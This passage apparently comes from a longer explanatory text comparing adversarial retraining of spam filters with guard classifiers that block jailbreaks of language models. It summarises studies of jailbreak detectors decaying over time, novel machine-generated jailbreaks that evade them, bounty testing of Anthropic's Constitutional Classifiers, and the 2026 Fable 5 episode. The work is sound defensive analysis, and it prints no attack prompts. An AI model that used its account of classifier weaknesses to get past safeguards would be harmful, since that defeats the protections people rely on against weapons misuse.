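Suppose the simulated spammer can delete two features per message. The spammer deletes features 1 and 2 to get past filter A, and the first round adds spam without those features to the training data. The retrained filter has to catch these messages using the other eight features, so it gives them more weight. The spammer then looks for the two deletions that do the most harm to the new filter. The procedure stops when no two deletions are enough to evade the filter, as with filter B. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this took between 5 and 20 rounds.

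The guarantee concerns the adversarial loss, which is the training loss after the simulated spammer has replaced each spam message with the best disguise. Li and colleagues prove that

lowest adversarial loss any filter could have ≤ total training loss in the last round

where both sides include the same penalty on large weights. The final training set contains the disguise that the spammer would choose for each message against the final filter, since otherwise the procedure would not have stopped. The total training loss therefore includes the loss from all of those disguises. It also includes the losses from the original spam and from earlier disguises, which cannot be negative. It follows that the final filter's own adversarial loss is no higher than the total, and the lowest possible adversarial loss cannot be higher than that.

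This guarantee is useful only if the total is small, and it covers only the training messages, not future mail. It requires the simulated spammer to find the best disguise, which is often too hard to compute, so a real spammer may find a better one than the simulation does. Li and colleagues use an approximate search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points, and they prove a weaker bound that depends on how often the search fails. The operator also has to keep every added message at full weight. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator removes some of them to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail.

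Retraining this way could increase false positives, because each round adds spam but no legitimate mail. Li and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered data, but that doesn't show how many legitimate messages a filter would block at a mail provider's threshold. On Enron mail with 30 features, retraining resisted evasion nearly as well as an earlier method that minimizes adversarial loss directly. That method becomes impractical with more than about 30 features, while retraining can handle much larger problems.

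Simulated evasions come with labels and are available before any spammer has used them, so they avoid the two slowest steps of the response. *EvoMail* (2025) applies the same idea with current tools. One program generates new disguises, including swapped characters and machine-written phishing text, while the detector learns from those it misses and keeps a compressed record of its failures. The detector reportedly did better than existing ones on public collections such as Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam and on artificial variants of them. Those collections are old, and the tests do not measure how long the detector would keep working against spammers whose disguises the program never generated.

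### Checking and releasing the replacement

A new filter needs to be tested on mail that arrived after the mail it was trained on. Kantchelian and colleagues split a malware collection into files from before and after mid-April, with 60,000 malicious files in each period, and concluded that evaluations should follow the order in which files appeared. Random cross-validation, the common alternative, mixes old and new examples in both the training and test sets, so it can hide the kind of decay that made the new filter necessary.

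The false positive rate is worth checking separately because it can change while other measures look stable. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of files and followed it for the next eleven. The detector's ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones hardly changed, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the detector caught less of it. With monthly retraining, its detection rate stayed between 96% and 99.5%.

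Canale recommends watching how many alerts a threshold produces as well as the quality of the ranking. A mail operator could watch the share of mail that the filter blocks, but this is a noisy signal, since it can rise simply because more spam is arriving.

Sometimes the operator can reset the threshold without retraining the filter. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector that remained effective for nine months without an update. The language models behind it are newer than the files, so their training data may have included information about the malware. On malware from another source, the detector still ranked files well, but the old threshold let about half of the malware through. The study recommends setting a new threshold for each source and leaving the rest of the detector unchanged. Resetting the threshold is much faster than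 retraining, but it can't restore evidence that spammers have removed.

Confirming a low false positive rate takes a lot of mail. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 randomly chosen legitimate messages, its operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. If it blocks one, the same confidence requires about 4,700 messages. A large provider receives that many almost immediately, but someone has to check that they are legitimate. The operator can reduce this work by running the new filter alongside the old one, without letting it block anything, and reviewing only the messages on which they differ. This finds errors the new filter introduces, but not those that both filters make. The test should also include older kinds of spam, because spammers sometimes return to abandoned techniques.

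Even then, a careful operator first gives the new filter to a small share of users and waits for complaints, while everyone else still depends on the old one. Filter B still blocks all the spam after its second loss, so the operator can spend two weeks on the release without exposing anyone. If the old filter is A after its second loss, spam reaches all the remaining users until the release is complete, and the operator must either leave them exposed or risk blocking everyone's legitimate mail with a filter that few people have tried.

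## The same race in filters that guard language models

AI companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of writing a request that get an answer anyway. Companies therefore add a guard classifier, which checks the request, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it looks harmful. Some people then look for jailbreaks that also get past the classifier, and the company collects examples and trains a new classifier.

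A company can replace a guard classifier much faster than the model it guards. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its own defenses are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The classifier therefore has to keep up with new jailbreaks, and they measured how quickly it falls behind without updates.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

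Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. They included only universal jailbreaks, which work with many different harmful requests. About 900 came from forums and websites where people share prompts, and the researchers checked these by hand because many of the original labels were wrong. They simulated the other 3,000 by taking 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website whose users voted on them, then drawing ten for each day, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote totals. They gave nearly every copy a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing requests.

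They trained a small language model as a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, so the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, more than 25 times as much.

The researchers also retrained the detector at regular intervals on all the data collected so far. In one version, people labelled every new prompt. In the other, the current detector labelled the new prompts and its successor learned from those labels, much as Chinavle and colleagues' classifiers for spam blogs did. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught after the initial training period.

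| Initial training data | Retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Human labels | Detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

After starting with a month of human labels, the detector could stay up to date by training on its own labels, with no further human labelling. Retraining monthly instead of weekly made no difference in the final month of data, when both versions caught 99.7%. A detector that started with only one week of human labels made more mistakes, and its successor was then trained on them. When it retrained only every two months, using its own labels did not help.

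Piet and colleagues tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. When retrained on half of the data, the detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Uncertain examples are useful for people to label, but the detector's own labels are probably wrong most often on these examples.

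Monitoring the margin works for jailbreak detectors as it does for spam filters. Each day, the researchers recorded the unchanged detector's lowest confidence on any jailbreak, and the four-week average of these values declined gradually.

These results probably make the operator's task look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The jailbreaks in their data changed partly in response to other defenses, as companies trained their models to resist the old ones. The simulation also reuses the same 76 jailbreaks, so a retrained detector has often already seen the same jailbreak attached to a different request.

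### When a new kind of attack arrives

The self-training detector did badly on attacks unlike those in its data. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak, it caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. Training on its own labels could not have corrected this, because it would have labelled most of the new attacks harmless.

The researchers built a second system to detect such attacks by what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives an answer that seems harmful, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others that the model normally refuses. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new kind, 79% of those of the other, and 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in the main data.

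The test relies on a property that an attacker cannot give up, because a universal jailbreak has to work with many requests. The conserved features of malicious PDF files are similar in this way. But the test runs only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and its false positive rate was 1%, ten times the rate the researchers wanted for blocking. It is therefore better suited to alerting analysts, who can add the new attack to the detector's training data.

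Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge a defense partly by how quickly it recovers from new kinds of attack. They propose a standard called continual adaptive robustness, in which both the attacker and the defender learn of new attack types over time. The defender has to meet three limits:

- The error on unaltered inputs never exceeds δ_c.
- While the attacker has an attack type that the defender doesn't know, or that the defender learned about less than Δt ago, the error under attack is at most δ_u.
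- At all other times, the error under attack is at most δ_k, which is no larger than δ_u.

The recovery period Δt corresponds to part of an operator's response time, and the looser limit δ_u sets how badly the defense may do during that period. Suppose that δ_k is 1% of spam missed, δ_u is 20% and Δt is four weeks, and that each further feature a spammer learns to corrupt counts as a new attack type. Filter B loses one feature every three weeks and misses no spam until week 21, when it misses all of it. If the operator has not replaced the filter by then, it exceeds the 20% limit at once, even if it is retrained within four weeks. The defense therefore needs both fast recovery and enough redundancy to keep working during the recovery.

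A classifier is easier to defend when it loses features one by one. A new type of attack can make most of its evidence useless at once, as the machine-generated jailbreaks seem to have done to Piet and colleagues' detector. The detector missed 86% to 90% of the successful ones, far above the 20% limit in the example, and watching for a gradual loss of confidence on older jailbreaks would not have given warning of this.

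The standard also starts the period Δt only when the defender learns of a new type of attack, so an attack that the defender never discovers can continue indefinitely at the looser limit. Dai and colleagues define a stricter version, adversarial resilience, in which the period begins when the attacker first has the attack. The defender then sees only the altered inputs, without labels or the originals, and has to learn from a few examples that attackers may be poisoning. In both versions the attacker's list of attacks only grows, so the defender must not forget older ones. That condition fits the spammers who returned to abandoned techniques.

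*Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues, also from 2024, studied learning from few examples. They gave a defender one example of each kind of jailbreak, used a language model to generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. They showed that a defender could repair a classifier quickly after seeing an attack. Companies have since put more effort into classifiers that are hard to get past in the first place.

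### How long guard classifiers withstand testing

Anthropic calls the guards on its Claude models Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written set of rules, or constitution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how successive versions held up against people who tried to break them for bounties. The testers looked for one universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

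| Guard | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier, then a more accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None by bounty testers |

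These hours measure how hard it is to evade a guard by the attacker's time instead of the number of changes. They are rough estimates because so few attacks succeeded. If the second guard had been no better than the first, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, but about one time in five they would find two or fewer by chance. The 100-hour figure comes from a single success. No bounty tester fully defeated the third guard, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

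Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's next version without finding a jailbreak that consistently got detailed answers to all eight questions. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. This rate matters as much as the hours of testing, just as false positives matter in mail filtering. The new version also needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads request and answer together.

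Testing hours do not translate directly into filter lifetime. A hundred people working separately on a public model put in 100 hours of effort every hour, though a crowd may not reach an insight 100 times faster than one person. However, attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks that had got past the first guard. Spammers face a similar problem when they try to disguise an advertisement without ruining it. The large difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, who think attackers could probably find others that do less damage to the answers.

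Any one classifier in Biggio and colleagues' spam filter could block a message, but only the second stage of Anthropic's two-stage guard can refuse. The first stage, which needs less computation, passes about 10% of traffic to the more accurate second stage. The layers are meant to keep computing costs and false positives down, but an attacker who gets past either one succeeds, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In the latest version, the second stage combines two classifiers that seem to pick up different signals, which is closer to the voting methods for spam.

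### Why the features no longer count

One part of the latest guard, a linear probe, is mathematically almost the same as an early spam filter. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes and generates text, then converts that sum into a probability of harm. In training, the researchers averaged the sums over a run of neighboring words or word fragments so that one odd value would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged as harmful.

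But the comparison with filters A and B ends there. A spammer can delete the word "money" without changing the message's other features, whereas rewording a request changes many of the model's internal numbers together, and most of them have no meaning that a person could name. An operator could count the numbers the probe uses, but that wouldn't show how many changes an attacker needs to make. Classifiers made by retraining a whole language model have no fixed list of features to count. The guarantees for voting and the planning figure K both assume such a list, so neither carries over directly.

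Filter lifetime and response time still matter, but a company has to estimate the lifetime from experiments instead of calculating it from the weights. It can record how many hours or queries testers need to get past a filter, compare classifiers that rely on different signals, and test each classifier on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

### When one miss is too many

Most users would be happy with a spam filter that let through three spam messages in a thousand. Suppose a guard classifier also catches 99.7% of attempts to get past it, and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 26% for 100 attempts and 95% for 1,000. If a single answer could help someone make a weapon, this chance matters more than the average detection rate. The harm also grows with the model's ability. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its Claude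 Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks in biology.

Successful jailbreaks can also spread faster than the company can respond. The website in Piet and colleagues' data existed to help people find jailbreaks that others had tested, and a few popular ones made up much of each day's simulated attacks. A successful spam template can spread too, but each extra copy in an inbox does little harm. People who copy a jailbreak may have much more dangerous aims than the person who found it.

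On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 because of one jailbreak technique. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

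Those 19 days are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier, because they include the time the government took to make its decisions. The miss may also have mattered less than the reaction suggests, since a miss does less harm when the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. James (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, reports that officials withdrew the controls after testing confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing.

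Quick repairs can inconvenience ordinary users. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined some of Fable 5's classifiers to respond to new threats. In August, the company was still sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5 for their research. These false positives are very broad by the standards of mail filtering, but they are easier to defend when letting a harmful request through could be catastrophic.

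An AI company can also hold back a model until its filter is ready, while a mail provider has to handle mail as it arrives. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing AI development to match its safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei discloses that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Such a pause lets the company do much of the testing and repair before the public can attack the new model's guard, but it gives no extra time to fix the classifiers on models already in use.
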